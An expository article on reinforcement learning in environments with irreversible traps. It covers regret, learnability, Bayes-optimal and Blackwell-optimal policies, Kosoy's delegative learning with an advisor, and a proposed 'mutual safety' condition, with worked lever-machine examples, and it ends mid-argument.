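# Mutual safety of optimal policies as a condition for learning in environments with traps

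## Why can some environments not be learned by trial and error?

Reinforcement learning is the study of agents that must act well in an unfamiliar environment. The agent takes an action, observes the result, receives a reward and repeats this indefinitely. Most of the theory relies on trial and error, in which the agent tries actions, records the results and shifts towards whatever earned the most reward. This works when the agent can recover from its errors, but some errors are permanent. A spacecraft that burns its last fuel on an experiment may learn something from it but will have no chance to use what it learned. Researchers call such a permanent loss a trap, and because of traps, no method can learn every environment.

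### Policies, discounting and regret

An environment is a rule that gives the probability of each possible observation and reward, depending on everything the agent has done and seen so far. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action based on what it has seen so far, and it may use randomness. The agent does not know its environment, but it has a list of candidates, called a hypothesis class. Each candidate is a hypothesis and specifies every probability exactly. We assume throughout that one hypothesis in the class is true.

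An agent faces a machine with three levers. Each pull yields a reward of 1 or 0, and each lever has its own constant chance of yielding 1. One hypothesis is that the chances for the first, second and third levers are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3. The other orderings of these numbers give five more hypotheses. If the agent considers all six possible, it knows that one lever yields 1 with probability 0.9, but not which one.

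To compare policies one needs a single number for an endless stream of rewards. The usual device is to choose a discount rate γ below one and to multiply the reward n steps ahead by γⁿ. With rewards between 0 and 1 the sum cannot exceed 1/(1−γ), so a further factor of (1−γ) brings it back into the range from 0 to 1:

value = (1−γ) · E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here E is the expectation over randomness in both the environment and the policy. Value in this sense is a weighted average of reward over the whole future, and a higher γ puts more of the weight on later rewards. The first hundred steps carry about 63 percent of the weight at γ = 0.99, but about one percent at γ = 0.9999.

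Value alone is a poor measure of learning, since some environments have little to offer even to an agent that knows them perfectly. The standard measure is regret. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, defines it, with the same factor of (1−γ), as the value of the best policy for the true environment minus the value of the policy actually followed. For a hypothesis k and a policy π:

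Regₖ(π, γ) = V*ₖ(γ) − Vₖ(π, γ)

At a regret of 0 the agent does as well as someone who knew the environment from the start.

Suppose the agent at the lever machine pulls each lever a hundred times and then stays with whichever gave a reward most often. If the levers' reward probabilities are (0.9, 0.5, 0.3), the agent loses 40 units of expected reward by testing the second lever instead of pulling the first, and 60 by testing the third. Each unit counts for at most 1−γ, so at γ = 0.9999 these 100 units add no more than 0.01 to the regret. The chance that the agent ends up with the wrong lever is below one in a thousand. If γ then moves closer to one and the agent lengthens its tests in proportion to 1/√(1−γ), it makes more mistakes, but each counts for so much less that the regret from testing shrinks to zero. The chance of choosing the wrong lever also shrinks to zero.

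### Why the limit is in the discount rate

The lever machine is an instance of a general definition. A hypothesis class is learnable if there is a family of policies π_γ, one for each discount rate, such that for every hypothesis k in the class

Regₖ(π_γ, γ) → 0 as γ → 1.

The agent does not know which hypothesis is true, so at any given γ it must use the same policy for all of them. The speed of convergence may differ between hypotheses. The definition comes from Kosoy's 2017 research note *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which states it in slightly more general terms.

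An agent with a constant discount factor γ never becomes patient. At γ = 0.99, even at step one million, most of the weight falls on the next few hundred steps, so an experiment that takes far longer than that to produce a benefit is never worthwhile. Hutter (2002), in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, notes that the effective horizon, roughly the stretch of future that carries most of the weight, stays finite under this kind of discounting, which rules out the convergence to the optimum that he wants. He instead uses a lifespan of m steps and lets m grow, or uses weights such as 1/k² for step k, which make the horizon lengthen over time.

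Judging an agent only by its future performance also hides the loss from a trap it has already entered, and longer horizons do not fix this. Suppose the test at step k is whether the agent does as well from then on as anyone could from the same position. An agent in a trap passes perfectly, since it can do no better. This is true of Hutter's second criterion, which concerns future value given the history so far. If value is instead counted from the first step and γ approaches one, a permanent loss at step three keeps its full weight, while the effect of any constant number of recoverable losses shrinks to zero.

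The definition allows a different policy for each γ, which matters even when the agent knows its environment. *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out that every fixed policy can fail in a single environment, although the class containing only that environment is always learnable. In one such environment, the agent earns nothing while it waits and may stop waiting only once. If it stops after n steps, it earns 1 per step for the next n² steps and nothing afterwards. At γ = 0.999999, stopping after 10,000 steps gives a value of about 0.99. When γ is much closer to 1, the same choice gives a value near 0, because the 100 million rewarded steps are then a small part of the future that counts. Any fixed policy either stops at some finite time or never stops, so its value tends to 0 as γ approaches 1, but a family of policies whose waiting time grows suitably with γ has a value that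 tends to 1. Using such a family requires somebody to set the planning horizon before the agent starts, as does the algorithm in Kosoy's 2019 paper.

### Two buttons and no test

An agent faces two buttons, A and B, and its first press permanently determines its reward. One button gives a reward of 1 at every step from then on, and the other gives 0. The good button is A under hypothesis X and B under hypothesis Y. Nothing the agent observes before the first press can distinguish the two hypotheses.

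Let p be the probability that the agent presses A first. The agent has seen nothing that could tell X from Y, so p is the same number under both. The value of its policy is p under X and 1−p under Y, while the best attainable value is 1 in either case. Hence

Reg_X = 1 − p and Reg_Y = p.

The two regrets add up to 1, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more. This holds for every policy and every discount rate, even as γ approaches one. A coin flip gives the best possible guarantee, a regret of exactly 1/2 under both hypotheses. An option to wait would not help if waiting earned nothing and revealed nothing, because it would only add a chance of never pressing. More memory or computing power would not help either, because the agent can only get the evidence it lacks by pressing.

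Kosoy opens the 2019 paper with a similar example. In one environment, the first action earns a reward of 1 for as long as the agent keeps taking it, and the second leads permanently to a state with reward 0. In the other environment, the two actions are swapped. She concludes that every algorithm has linear regret in at least one of these environments. This means that the total loss grows in proportion to the planning horizon, so the regret normalised by the factor (1−γ) does not tend to zero, as in the previous example.

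The agent at the buttons fails because its first wrong move loses 1, whereas the first wrong move at the lever machine loses less than 1−γ. The amount of ignorance does not explain the failure, since the agent at the lever machine has six hypotheses to choose from and the agent at the buttons has only two.

Each of the two hypotheses is learnable on its own. If X is the only hypothesis in the class, pressing A has no regret, and if Y is the only one, pressing B has none. Any single environment is learnable, however many disasters it contains, because regret compares the agent with the best policy for that environment, and an agent with one hypothesis can follow that policy from the first step. But the class containing both X and Y is not learnable. Neither is any larger class that includes them, such as the class of all computable environments, because a family of policies that learned the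 larger class would also learn the pair.

Whether a class of environments is learnable also depends on whether the uncertainty lies between hypotheses or within one. Suppose that a fair coin inside the environment decides, at the first press, which button is the good one. There is then one hypothesis instead of two. Its best policy has a value of 1/2, and every policy that presses immediately attains that value, so regret is zero. The agent's prospects are the same as if it thought X and Y equally likely, and only the benchmark for regret has changed. Learnability therefore measures whether an agent can make up for not knowing which hypothesis is true, and an agent can still do badly when the class is learnable.

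Kosoy describes two common ways to avoid the problem. One is to assume that the environment has no traps. The other is to divide time into episodes. In one version, the environment returns to its starting state after each episode. In another, the theorist compares the agent in each episode with an optimal policy that starts from the state the agent's earlier behaviour led to, so an agent that pressed the wrong button in the first episode has no regret in the second. Algorithms with the latter kind of guarantee, if they cover sufficiently general classes of environments, eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they explore by trying everything. This may be acceptable in a simulator, but Kosoy gives surgery, rescue work and the control of expensive machinery as examples where it is not, in cases where no simulation captures enough of the real situation.

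### What a Bayesian agent can learn

Even an agent that reasons carefully can fail in these environments. A Bayesian agent starts from a prior, which assigns a probability to each hypothesis before the agent acts, and follows the Bayes-optimal policy, the one with the highest expected value averaged over the prior. In the two-button example, an agent with a prior of 0.9 on X sensibly presses A, but if Y is true, its regret is 1.

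However, suppose a class of environments is countable, meaning its members can be listed as first, second, third and so on, and the prior gives every member positive weight. If any family of policies learns the class, then the Bayes-optimal policies, one for each γ, learn it too.

The proof is short. Write ζ(k) for the prior weight of hypothesis k, and consider the average regret of a policy over the prior. It equals the average of the best attainable values minus the average value of the policy. The former does not depend on the policy, so whichever policy maximises average value also minimises average regret. Now let β_γ be the Bayes-optimal policies and π_γ any family that learns the class. For every hypothesis k,

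ζ(k) · Regₖ(β_γ, γ) ≤ Σⱼ ζ(j) · Regⱼ(β_γ, γ) ≤ Σⱼ ζ(j) · Regⱼ(π_γ, γ).

The left-hand inequality holds because regret is never negative, so a single term cannot exceed the sum. The right-hand inequality holds because β_γ has the least average regret. If the class is finite, the last sum tends to zero because each term does. If the class is infinite, then for any ε > 0, some finite set of hypotheses holds all but a share ε of the prior. The contribution of this set tends to zero, and the remaining hypotheses contribute at most ε because regret is at most 1. Since ε is arbitrary, the whole sum tends to zero. Dividing by the constant ζ(k) then shows that the regret of β_γ under hypothesis k also tends to zero.

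Hutter proved an earlier form of this theorem in 2002, for average reward over a lifespan that grows without limit. He used "self-optimizing" to describe policies that approach the optimum in every environment of the class. *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives the version for γ approaching one, and its appendix extends the result to policies that are Bayes-optimal only in the limit. The extension is useful because computing an exactly Bayes-optimal policy is intractable even for a few small environments.

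The guarantee for hypothesis k weakens as its prior weight ζ(k) shrinks. If some family of policies keeps regret below 0.001 under every hypothesis, the inequality only guarantees that the Bayes-optimal agent's regret stays below 0.1 under a hypothesis with a prior weight of 0.01. It guarantees nothing under a hypothesis with weight zero, where the agent may do as badly as the environment permits.

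The theorem shows that if any method learns a class in the limit, Bayes-optimal policies do too, for any prior that gives every hypothesis in the class nonzero probability. There is therefore no need to look for a special learning method. A companion result in *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that a countable class is learnable if every finite subset of it is. The proof uses, for each n, a family of policies that learns the first n hypotheses, and switches to that family only when γ is close enough to one that its regret under each of those hypotheses is below 1/n. An unlearnable countable class must therefore contain a finite set of hypotheses that cannot be learned together, such as X and Y.

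Which classes are learnable is still an open question. The theorem assumes learnability and does not include a way to recognise it. A more useful condition could be checked from the hypotheses and their best policies, without first constructing a learner. One candidate is mutual safety, which means that the best policy for each hypothesis never does permanent damage under any of the others. The two-button example fails this condition because pressing A is best under X and ruinous under Y. The condition does not appear in the literature as a named theorem, but Kosoy's 2019 paper contains the definitions needed to make it exact.

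## What does it mean for one hypothesis's best policy to be safe in another?

An agent can follow one hypothesis's best policy under another hypothesis only if the two share the same states and actions. The simplest models that allow this are finite Markov decision processes, the standard models of reinforcement learning. Such a process has finite sets of states and actions, a starting state, a reward for each state, and a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action. The agent always sees its current state, and the past affects the future only through that state.

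In the main theorem of Kosoy's 2019 paper, all hypotheses share the same states, actions, starting state and reward function. Each hypothesis combines a policy for an advisor, to whom the agent can delegate actions, with a transition rule Tₖ(t | s, a), the probability under hypothesis k that action a leads from state s to state t. Mutual safety concerns an agent without an advisor, so its hypotheses differ only in the transition rule. Raskin and Sankur had already studied processes with a set of transition rules in *Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes* (2014). They wanted a single controller with guaranteed performance under every rule, even where the controller could not tell the rules apart.

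Assuming a known reward function is less restrictive than it sounds, because uncertainty about rewards can be expressed as uncertainty about transitions. The lever machine needs only three states: "win" with reward 1, "lose" with reward 0, and "pit" with reward 0 and no way out. The agent starts in "lose" and knows these rewards, but doesn't know where each lever leads. Under the hypothesis (0.9, 0.5, pit), the first lever leads to "win" with probability 0.9 and otherwise to "lose", the second leads to either with probability 0.5, and the third leads to "pit".

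### The best policy for a patient agent

Let Vₖ(s, γ) be the highest value that any policy can attain from state s under hypothesis k, and let Qₖ(s, a, γ) be the highest value it can attain if its first action is a. With R(s) for the reward in state s,

Qₖ(s, a, γ) = (1−γ) · R(s) + γ · Σₜ Tₖ(t | s, a) · Vₖ(t, γ).

An action is optimal at s if no other action has a higher Q there. A policy that takes an optimal action in every state attains V in every state.

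The optimal action can change as γ rises, sometimes more than once. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, give an example in which the agent chooses once among three courses, after which all rewards are 0. Course a gives a reward of 1 immediately. Course b gives rewards of 0, 6 and −8 in successive steps, and course c gives 0, 8/3 and −16/9. Without the factor (1−γ), their values are 1, 6γ − 8γ² and (8/3)γ − (16/9)γ². Course a is best for γ below 1/4, course b is best between 1/4 and 1/2, and course a is best again above 1/2, although course c ties with it at exactly 3/4. They also construct processes in which two policies alternate as the optimum over arbitrarily many intervals. Defining the "best policy" by a single high γ could therefore pick out the wrong one.

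These reversals always stop before γ reaches one. David Blackwell proved in 1962 that every finite Markov decision process has a policy that is optimal for every discount rate close enough to one. In Grand-Clément and Petrik's outline of the proof, the values of a fixed policy solve a system of linear equations whose coefficients depend on γ. Each value is therefore a ratio of two polynomials in γ, and so is the difference between the values of two policies. Such a difference is either zero for all γ or zero at only finitely many points. There are finitely many policies to compare (27 for the lever machine), so there is a discount rate below one above which no two of them change places. A policy that is optimal at any rate above this one stays optimal as γ rises toward one.

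Researchers call such a policy Blackwell-optimal. Let A∗ₖ(s) be the set of actions that are optimal at state s for every γ above the threshold. Any policy that takes an action from A∗ₖ(s) at each s is Blackwell-optimal for hypothesis k.

The threshold can be extremely close to one. In *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*, Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026) cite examples with n states in which 1/(1−γ) at the threshold is of the order of 2^(n/3), or about a million steps for 60 states. Their paper concerns two-player games, but they also show that fixing one player's policy can produce a one-player process whose threshold is at least as close to one as the game's.

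### Delay and permanent loss

Kosoy defines V⁰ₖ(s) and Q⁰ₖ(s, a) as the limits of Vₖ(s, γ) and Qₖ(s, a, γ) as γ approaches one. The limits exist because, above the threshold, Vₖ is the value of a single policy, which is a ratio of polynomials that stays between 0 and 1. In the limit the immediate reward drops out of the formula for Q, which leaves

Q⁰ₖ(s, a) = Σₜ Tₖ(t | s, a) · V⁰ₖ(t).

The set A⁰ₖ(s) consists of the actions that maximise Q⁰ₖ(s, a). These actions are value-preserving, meaning that the expected V⁰ of the next state equals the V⁰ of the current one. Every other action is a trap. V⁰ equals the best attainable long-run average reward, traditionally called the optimal gain, so Zurek and Chen (2025), in *Faster Fixed-Point Methods for Multichain MDPs*, describe traps as gain-dropping actions.

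Under (0.9, 0.5, pit), an agent in "lose" can get a value of 0.9γ by always pulling the first lever. Pulling the second lever once and then returning to the first loses 0.4γ(1−γ), which is about 0.004 at γ = 0.99 and 0.00004 at γ = 0.9999. Pulling the third lever once loses 0.9γ, which is 0.891 at γ = 0.99 and nearly 0.9 at γ = 0.9999. So Q⁰ is 0.9 for the first two levers and 0 for the third, and A⁰ contains the first two.

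The same separation holds in every finite process. Kosoy measures the cost of a recoverable error by the steepest slope of Vₖ as a function of γ above the threshold. If tₖ is a bound on that slope, Vₖ(s, γ) differs from its limit V⁰ₖ(s) by at most tₖ(1−γ). She describes tₖ(1−γ) as roughly the most that a nonfatal error can cost, and an exact bound takes only a little algebra. For a value-preserving action a, Vₖ(s, γ) is at most V⁰ₖ(s) + tₖ(1−γ), while Qₖ(s, a, γ) is at least γ(V⁰ₖ(s) − tₖ(1−γ)). Subtracting gives

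Vₖ(s, γ) − Qₖ(s, a, γ) ≤ (1 + 2tₖ)(1−γ).

The right-hand side vanishes as γ approaches one. For a trap, the difference tends to V⁰ₖ(s) − Q⁰ₖ(s, a), which is positive. A finite process has finitely many state–action pairs, so there is a smallest positive gap Δ, and in the limit the difference is at least Δ for every trap. Zurek and Chen show that an agent takes at most 1/Δ gain-dropping actions in total on average, whatever its policy, because V⁰ starts at no more than 1, no action raises its expected value, and each trap lowers it by at least Δ.

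A value-preserving action is harmless in the limit if the agent takes it once, but not if it takes it for ever. Kosoy proves that regret is the discounted sum of the losses from each action:

Regₖ(π, γ) = Σₙ γⁿ · E[Vₖ(sₙ, γ) − Qₖ(sₙ, aₙ, γ)],

where sₙ and aₙ are the state and action at step n. An agent that always pulls the second lever loses 0.4γ(1−γ) every time, and the sum is 0.4γ. It never enters a trap, yet its regret does not vanish. It could still correct its policy at any moment and do nearly as well as if it had never erred, whereas an agent in the pit has nothing left to correct.

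Traps are also a narrower category than irreversible actions. Zurek and Chen point out that an action that lowers the gain always has some chance of leading to a state from which no policy is certain to return. But an irreversible action doesn't have to lower the gain. If a door locks behind the agent but leads to an identical lever machine, the agent can't go back but loses nothing. A trap also doesn't have to make ruin certain. A lever with a 1 percent chance of dropping the agent into the pit has a Q⁰ of 0.891 when the best alternative has 0.9, so it is a trap with a gap of 0.009.

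### The condition in symbols

Within a single hypothesis, Kosoy describes a "sane" advisor as one who takes only value-preserving actions (the set A⁰) and takes an optimal action (one in A∗) with at least some fixed probability. Mutual safety instead compares the optimal actions of one hypothesis with the value-preserving actions of the others.

A hypothesis class is mutually safe if every hypothesis i has a policy πᵢ such that, for every state s and every hypothesis j,

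πᵢ(s) ∈ A∗ᵢ(s) and πᵢ(s) ∈ A⁰ⱼ(s).

When j = i, the second requirement follows from the first, since an action with the highest Q at every γ near one also has the highest Q in the limit. The condition therefore only has force between different hypotheses. And because one can choose πᵢ separately at each state, it amounts to a statement about sets of actions. For every hypothesis i and state s,

A∗ᵢ(s) ∩ ⋂ⱼ A⁰ⱼ(s) ≠ ∅.

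In words, at least one optimal action of i must be value-preserving under every hypothesis in the class.

For the lever machine, the sets are the same in "win" and "lose". All levers are equally good in the pit, so that state never causes a failure.

| Hypothesis | Blackwell-optimal levers | Value-preserving levers |
|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.5, pit) | 1 | 1, 2 |
| (0.5, 0.9, pit) | 2 | 1, 2 |
| (pit, 0.5, 0.9) | 3 | 2, 3 |

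The pair (0.9, 0.5, pit) and (0.5, 0.9, pit) satisfies the mutual safety condition. Lever 1 is optimal under the first hypothesis and lever 2 is optimal under the second, and both levers preserve value under either hypothesis. Lever 3 leads to the pit under both.

The pair (0.9, 0.5, pit) and (pit, 0.5, 0.9) fails the condition. Lever 1 is the only optimal lever under the first hypothesis, and it leads to the pit under the second. Likewise, lever 3 is the only optimal lever under the second and leads to the pit under the first. Lever 2 preserves value under both hypotheses but is optimal under neither, so a common safe action is not enough to satisfy the condition. The six orderings of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3 satisfy it because none contains a trap.

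### Ties between optimal actions

When several actions are optimal at a state, the definition requires only one of them to be safe. For example, levers 1 and 3 are equally good under (0.9, 0.5, 0.9). If the other hypothesis is (0.5, 0.9, pit), the pair meets the definition when π takes lever 1. Someone who considers the whole class when planning can choose lever 1, but software that computes an optimal policy for each hypothesis separately might return lever 3, which leads to the pit under the second hypothesis. A guarantee that holds however ties are broken requires every optimal action to be safe, so the condition becomes A∗ᵢ(s) ⊆ A⁰ⱼ(s) for all i, j and s.

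Ties also mean that checking a class two hypotheses at a time can give the wrong answer. For example, every pair from (0.9, 0.9, 0.5), (pit, 0.5, 0.9) and (0.5, pit, 0.9) passes, because the first hypothesis has two optimal levers and, under either of the others, only one of those levers leads to the pit. All three together fail, because lever 3 is the only lever that never leads to the pit, and it is not optimal under the first hypothesis. If every hypothesis has a unique optimal action at each state, the pairwise check is sufficient.

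The condition is not as lenient about near-ties. If the third lever in (0.9, 0.5, 0.9) gives a reward with probability 0.901, it becomes the only optimal lever, and the pair with (0.5, 0.9, pit) fails, even though always pulling lever 1 would have a regret of only about 0.001 under the first hypothesis. An arbitrarily small change in the hypotheses can therefore make mutual safety fail.

Blackwell optimality also makes the condition strict because even a temporary advantage can decide which policy is optimal. Allamigeon and colleagues describe a series of criteria, from long-run average reward alone up to Blackwell optimality, in which each successive criterion lets smaller temporary advantages decide between policies. Suppose that, under one hypothesis, lever 1 gives a reward with probability 0.9, lever 2 gives a reward with probability 0.5, and lever 3 gives a certain reward of 1 on its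 first pull and nothing afterwards. The Blackwell-optimal policy pulls lever 3 once to collect this bonus, so the class fails the condition if it also contains (0.5, 0.9, pit), where lever 3 is a trap. Yet ignoring the bonus would lose only 0.1γ(1−γ), which tends to zero as γ approaches 1. One could relax the condition by requiring only that each hypothesis has some safe policy with the best long-run average reward, since whether regret tends to zero doesn't depend on anything finer than that average.

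### States that the best policy never visits

So far the condition covers all states, including those that no agent could reach. Deleting states that are unreachable from the start under every hypothesis doesn't affect anything the agent might do. A weaker version of the condition checks πᵢ only at the states that πᵢ visits with positive probability when hypothesis i is true.

The weaker version is easier to satisfy, but it does not always protect agents that change their minds. For example, suppose an agent starts in the first of two rooms, each with a lever, and a door leads from the first room to the second. Under both hypotheses, the lever in the first room gives a reward with probability 0.6. Under hypothesis i, the lever in the second room gives a reward with probability 0.3, and an exit leads back to the first room. Under hypothesis j, the lever in the second room gives a reward with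 probability 0.9, and the exit leads to a pit.

The best policy for i is to stay in the first room, which does no permanent damage under j because the door remains available. The best policy for j is to go to the second room and pull the lever there, which does no permanent damage under i because the agent can come back. This pair satisfies the weaker version of the condition. But an agent that first acts on j and then switches to i will be in the second room, where the best action under i is to take the exit. If j is true, taking the exit puts the agent in the pit. The pair fails the full version of the condition, which also requires the best policy for i to be safe under j from the second room.

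An agent that stayed with one policy until the evidence refuted its hypothesis would avoid this. As long as it follows πᵢ from the start, it can reach an unchecked state only through a transition that has probability zero under i, and then it knows that i is false. In the two rooms, a patient enough agent could also pull the second lever until it could tell from the payoffs which hypothesis was true. The full version protects agents that switch policies before they know which hypothesis is true.

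### Checking a class in polynomial time

One can decide whether a complete list of hypotheses is mutually safe by computing A⁰ and A∗ for each hypothesis and intersecting the sets at each state. Published algorithms can compute both.

For A⁰, Ávila and Junca (2018), in *On reachability of Markov chains*, set out a linear program that yields the best long-run average reward from every state. A linear program minimises a weighted sum of unknowns under linear constraints, and standard solvers do this in polynomial time. With equal weights, the program for one hypothesis is to minimise Σₛ v(s) so that, for every state s and action a,

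v(s) ≥ Σₜ T(t | s, a) · v(t)

v(s) ≥ R(s) + Σₜ T(t | s, a) · h(t) − h(s).

The solution for v is V⁰. Under the first constraint, no action can raise the expected long-run average. The unknowns h(s) in the second constraint account for the temporary advantage of starting in one state rather than another. The lever machine has three states and three actions, so there are six unknowns and 18 constraints. From V⁰ one calculates Q⁰ for every state and action and keeps the actions for which Q⁰ equals V⁰. The calculation has to use exact fractions because a rounding error could make a value-preserving action look like a trap.

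For A∗, Grand-Clément and Petrik give a formula for a discount rate that is guaranteed to exceed the Blackwell threshold, based on the number of states and the fractions in the transition rule and rewards. At that rate the optimal actions are exactly the Blackwell-optimal ones, and another linear program finds them. For the lever machine with probabilities in tenths, the formula gives 1−γ ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁵². An algorithm whose running time grew with 1/(1−γ) would take far too long, but a linear program only has to handle numbers with about fifty digits, and the number of digits grows polynomially with the size of the problem. The rate is also much higher than necessary in this case, since lever 1 is optimal under (0.9, 0.5, pit) at every positive discount rate. In *Polynomial-Time Computation of Strong and n-Present-Value Optimal Policies in Markov Decision Chains*, O'Sullivan and Veinott (2017)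 also find a Blackwell-optimal policy in polynomial time, but through a sequence of subproblems that satisfy successively finer criteria.

Checking N hypotheses therefore takes 2N linear programs. At each state, one then intersects the N value-preserving sets and looks for an optimal action of each hypothesis in the intersection. Across all states, this takes a number of comparisons proportional to N times the number of states times the number of actions. Deciding whether a class is learnable at all is NP-hard, so mutual safety is a more practical test.

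The relaxed and weaker versions are also easy to check. The check for the version based on average reward deletes from hypothesis i every action that is a trap under some hypothesis, then solves for V⁰ again. The hypothesis passes if every state still has an action and V⁰ has not fallen in any state. The check for the version that covers only visited states starts with the safe optimal actions of i. It deletes every state that has none, then every action that might lead to a deleted state under i, and repeats both deletions until nothing changes. The hypothesis passes if the starting state remains.

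Polynomial time here means polynomial in the length of the list, and a short description can describe a very long list. For example, a machine with 20 levers, each of which may or may not lead to the pit, gives more than a million hypotheses.

### Unavoidable ends and fixed discount rates

A trap is a loss relative to the best attainable outcome, so a bad outcome that no policy can avoid is not a trap. Suppose each pull of any lever also has a one in 10,000 chance of breaking the machine for good. Every policy that stays out of the pit now ends with a broken machine, so V⁰ is 0 in every state. All actions are then value-preserving, including pulling the lever that leads to the pit. Even the pair (0.9, 0.5, pit) and (pit, 0.5, 0.9) becomes mutually safe. The class is also learnable, but only because the best attainable value tends to zero, so the regret of every policy does too.

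This is little help to an agent with a definite planning horizon. At γ = 0.99, an agent that knows the best lever can get a value of about 0.88 from the breakable machine, and pulling the wrong lever destroys all of it. The attainable value falls below 0.01 only when γ is around 0.999999.

An action can also be harmless in the limit but ruinous in practice. Suppose the third lever, instead of leading to the pit, jams an otherwise unbreakable machine for 1,000 steps and then returns the agent to "lose". Pulling the lever is value-preserving, because the fraction of value lost to a fixed delay goes to zero as γ approaches 1. But at any given γ the agent loses a fraction 1 − γ¹⁰⁰⁰ of the attainable value, which is more than 99.99 percent at γ = 0.99, about 10 percent at γ = 0.9999 and 0.1 percent at γ = 0.999999.

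At a fixed discount rate, being a trap is therefore a matter of degree. A natural measure is the fraction of value lost, (V − Q)/V. This also corrects the result for the breakable machine, where the pit removes all the attainable value at every γ. An action could then count as safe if it loses no more than, say, 1 percent. Mutual safety would depend on both this tolerance and γ. Small losses could also add up. If each of 500 actions permanently removed 1 percent of the remaining value, less than 1 percent of the original value would be left. A version of the condition for fixed γ would therefore have to limit the total loss over the agent's whole path as well as the loss from each action.

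## Does mutual safety make a class learnable?

A mutually safe class is learnable if it is finite and every hypothesis in it is a finite Markov decision process. Most of the proof comes from a theorem in Kosoy's 2019 paper about agents that can ask for help. The agent needs no help under mutual safety, so the theorem becomes a guarantee for an agent acting alone. This last step is short, but it is not in her paper.

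### Learning with an occasional helper

Kosoy calls her setting delegative reinforcement learning. At each step the agent either acts itself or lets an advisor act in its place. The agent then sees the advisor's action and the next state. Each hypothesis k includes a policy σₖ for the advisor, who takes action a at state s with probability σₖ(a | s).

The theorem assumes that the advisor is sane. For a number ε between 0 and 1, a policy σ is ε-sane under hypothesis k if two things hold at every state s:

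- σ(a | s) is positive only for actions a in A⁰ₖ(s), the value-preserving actions
- σ(a | s) is greater than ε for at least one action a in A∗ₖ(s), the Blackwell-optimal actions.

Such an advisor never enters a trap but may perform poorly. The pair (0.9, 0.5, pit) and (pit, 0.5, 0.9) is not mutually safe. Suppose the advisor knows which hypothesis is true but pulls lever 2 90% of the time and the best lever 10% of the time. This advisor is ε-sane for every ε below 0.1 and earns 0.54 per step on average. An agent can delegate until the advisor pulls lever 1 or 3, which reveals the true hypothesis. This takes ten delegations on average, and the nine pulls of lever 2 lower the agent's normalized discounted reward by about 0.0004 at γ = 0.9999. From then on the agent earns 0.9 per step.

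The agent can therefore do much better than its advisor. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) instead measure regret against the advisor's own performance, so an agent that earned 0.54 in this example would have no regret. In return, their agent needs no list of hypotheses and can face infinitely many states, provided it can transfer what it learns between similar ones. They point out that Kosoy's method has to compute a Bayesian posterior, which is intractable without strong assumptions such as a finite list of hypotheses.

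The main theorem of Kosoy's *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* required an advisor whose most likely action was the optimal one. Later that year, *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (Kosoy, 2017) replaced this requirement with a version of the sanity condition, for finite Markov decision processes whose rewards the agent can observe.

### The algorithm and its regret

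The algorithm in the 2019 paper is a form of posterior sampling: the agent draws a hypothesis from its current beliefs, follows that hypothesis's optimal policy for a while, updates its beliefs and draws again. With N hypotheses, the agent starts by giving each a probability of 1/N and then repeats these steps:

1. At the start of an episode of T steps, it draws a hypothesis i according to its current probabilities.
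2. At each state s, it looks up πᵢ(s), an optimal action under i that i's advisor takes with probability above ε. If the advisor might take this action under every hypothesis that still has positive probability, the agent takes it. Otherwise it delegates.
3. After each step, it updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule, using the new state and, if it delegated, the advisor's action. It then sets every probability below a threshold η to zero and rescales the others.
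4. If it drops hypothesis i before the episode ends, it spends the remaining steps on actions that the advisor might take under every remaining hypothesis, and delegates where there are none.

The check in step 2 keeps the agent out of traps. A sane advisor takes only value-preserving actions, so any action that passes the check is value-preserving under every remaining hypothesis. That includes the true hypothesis, unless the agent has dropped it by mistake.

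Kosoy proves that the regret of this algorithm, averaged over the N hypotheses, is at most a constant C times

ηN + t̄/T + √((1−γ)T ln N / η) + ((1−γ)T ln N / η²)(1/ε + |A|).

Here |A| is the number of actions and t̄ is the average of tₖ over the hypotheses, where tₖ is the slope that limits the loss from a recoverable error.

The term ηN covers the chance that the agent drops the true hypothesis, which is at most η(N−1). The term t̄/T covers the loss from changing course. Each episode can leave the agent in a less convenient state, with a loss of order tₖ(1−γ), and about 1/((1−γ)T) episodes fall within the effective horizon.

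The square root comes from the reward lost by following wrong hypotheses. If the sampled policies earn less than the true hypothesis's policy would, the rewards must depend on which hypothesis is true, so the agent learns something by observing them. Kosoy shows that an episode with an expected shortfall of d per step yields at least 2ηd² of information about the true hypothesis. The agent's initial uncertainty, in the same units, is only ln N. With two hypotheses and η = 0.1, the agent can therefore expect at most about 350 episodes with a shortfall of 0.1 or more.

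The last term comes from delegation. The agent delegates only when the remaining hypotheses differ on what the advisor might do, so each delegation is also informative. The expected number of delegations is at most of order ln N/(ηε).

A smaller η makes it less likely that the agent drops the true hypothesis, but it weakens the guarantee on how fast the agent learns. Longer episodes reduce the cost of changing course, but they also prolong each mistake. Kosoy balances these effects by letting η shrink in proportion to (1−γ)^(1/4) and T grow in proportion to (1−γ)^(−1/4). Once γ is close enough to one, the regret under every hypothesis is then less than

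C · (N⁶ ln N · (1/ε + |A|) · (t̄ + 1) · (1−γ))^(1/4).

This bound is the 2019 paper's Corollary 1. It tends to zero as γ approaches one, but slowly, since halving the bound takes a horizon 16 times as long. The bound also depends heavily on the number of hypotheses, N, partly because Kosoy converts a bound on average regret over the hypotheses into a bound for each one. Regret is never negative, so one hypothesis's regret can be as much as N times the average. This conversion accounts for four of the six powers of N under the root.

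In *More precise regret bound for DRL*, a 2018 research note, Kosoy relates the slope tₖ to how quickly the states visited by the optimal policy settle into their long-run pattern. Under (0.9, 0.5, pit), they settle after one pull because the next state does not depend on whether the last pull won. Her formula then gives a limit of about 1.9, while direct calculation gives a slope of 0.9.

### Doing without the advisor

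Now suppose that the class is mutually safe and that nobody is available to help. Mutual safety provides a policy πᵢ for each hypothesis i, whose action at every state is optimal under i and value-preserving under all the others. Imagine an advisor who picks one of these N policies uniformly at random at each step and takes its action:

σ(a | s) = (number of i with πᵢ(s) = a) / N.

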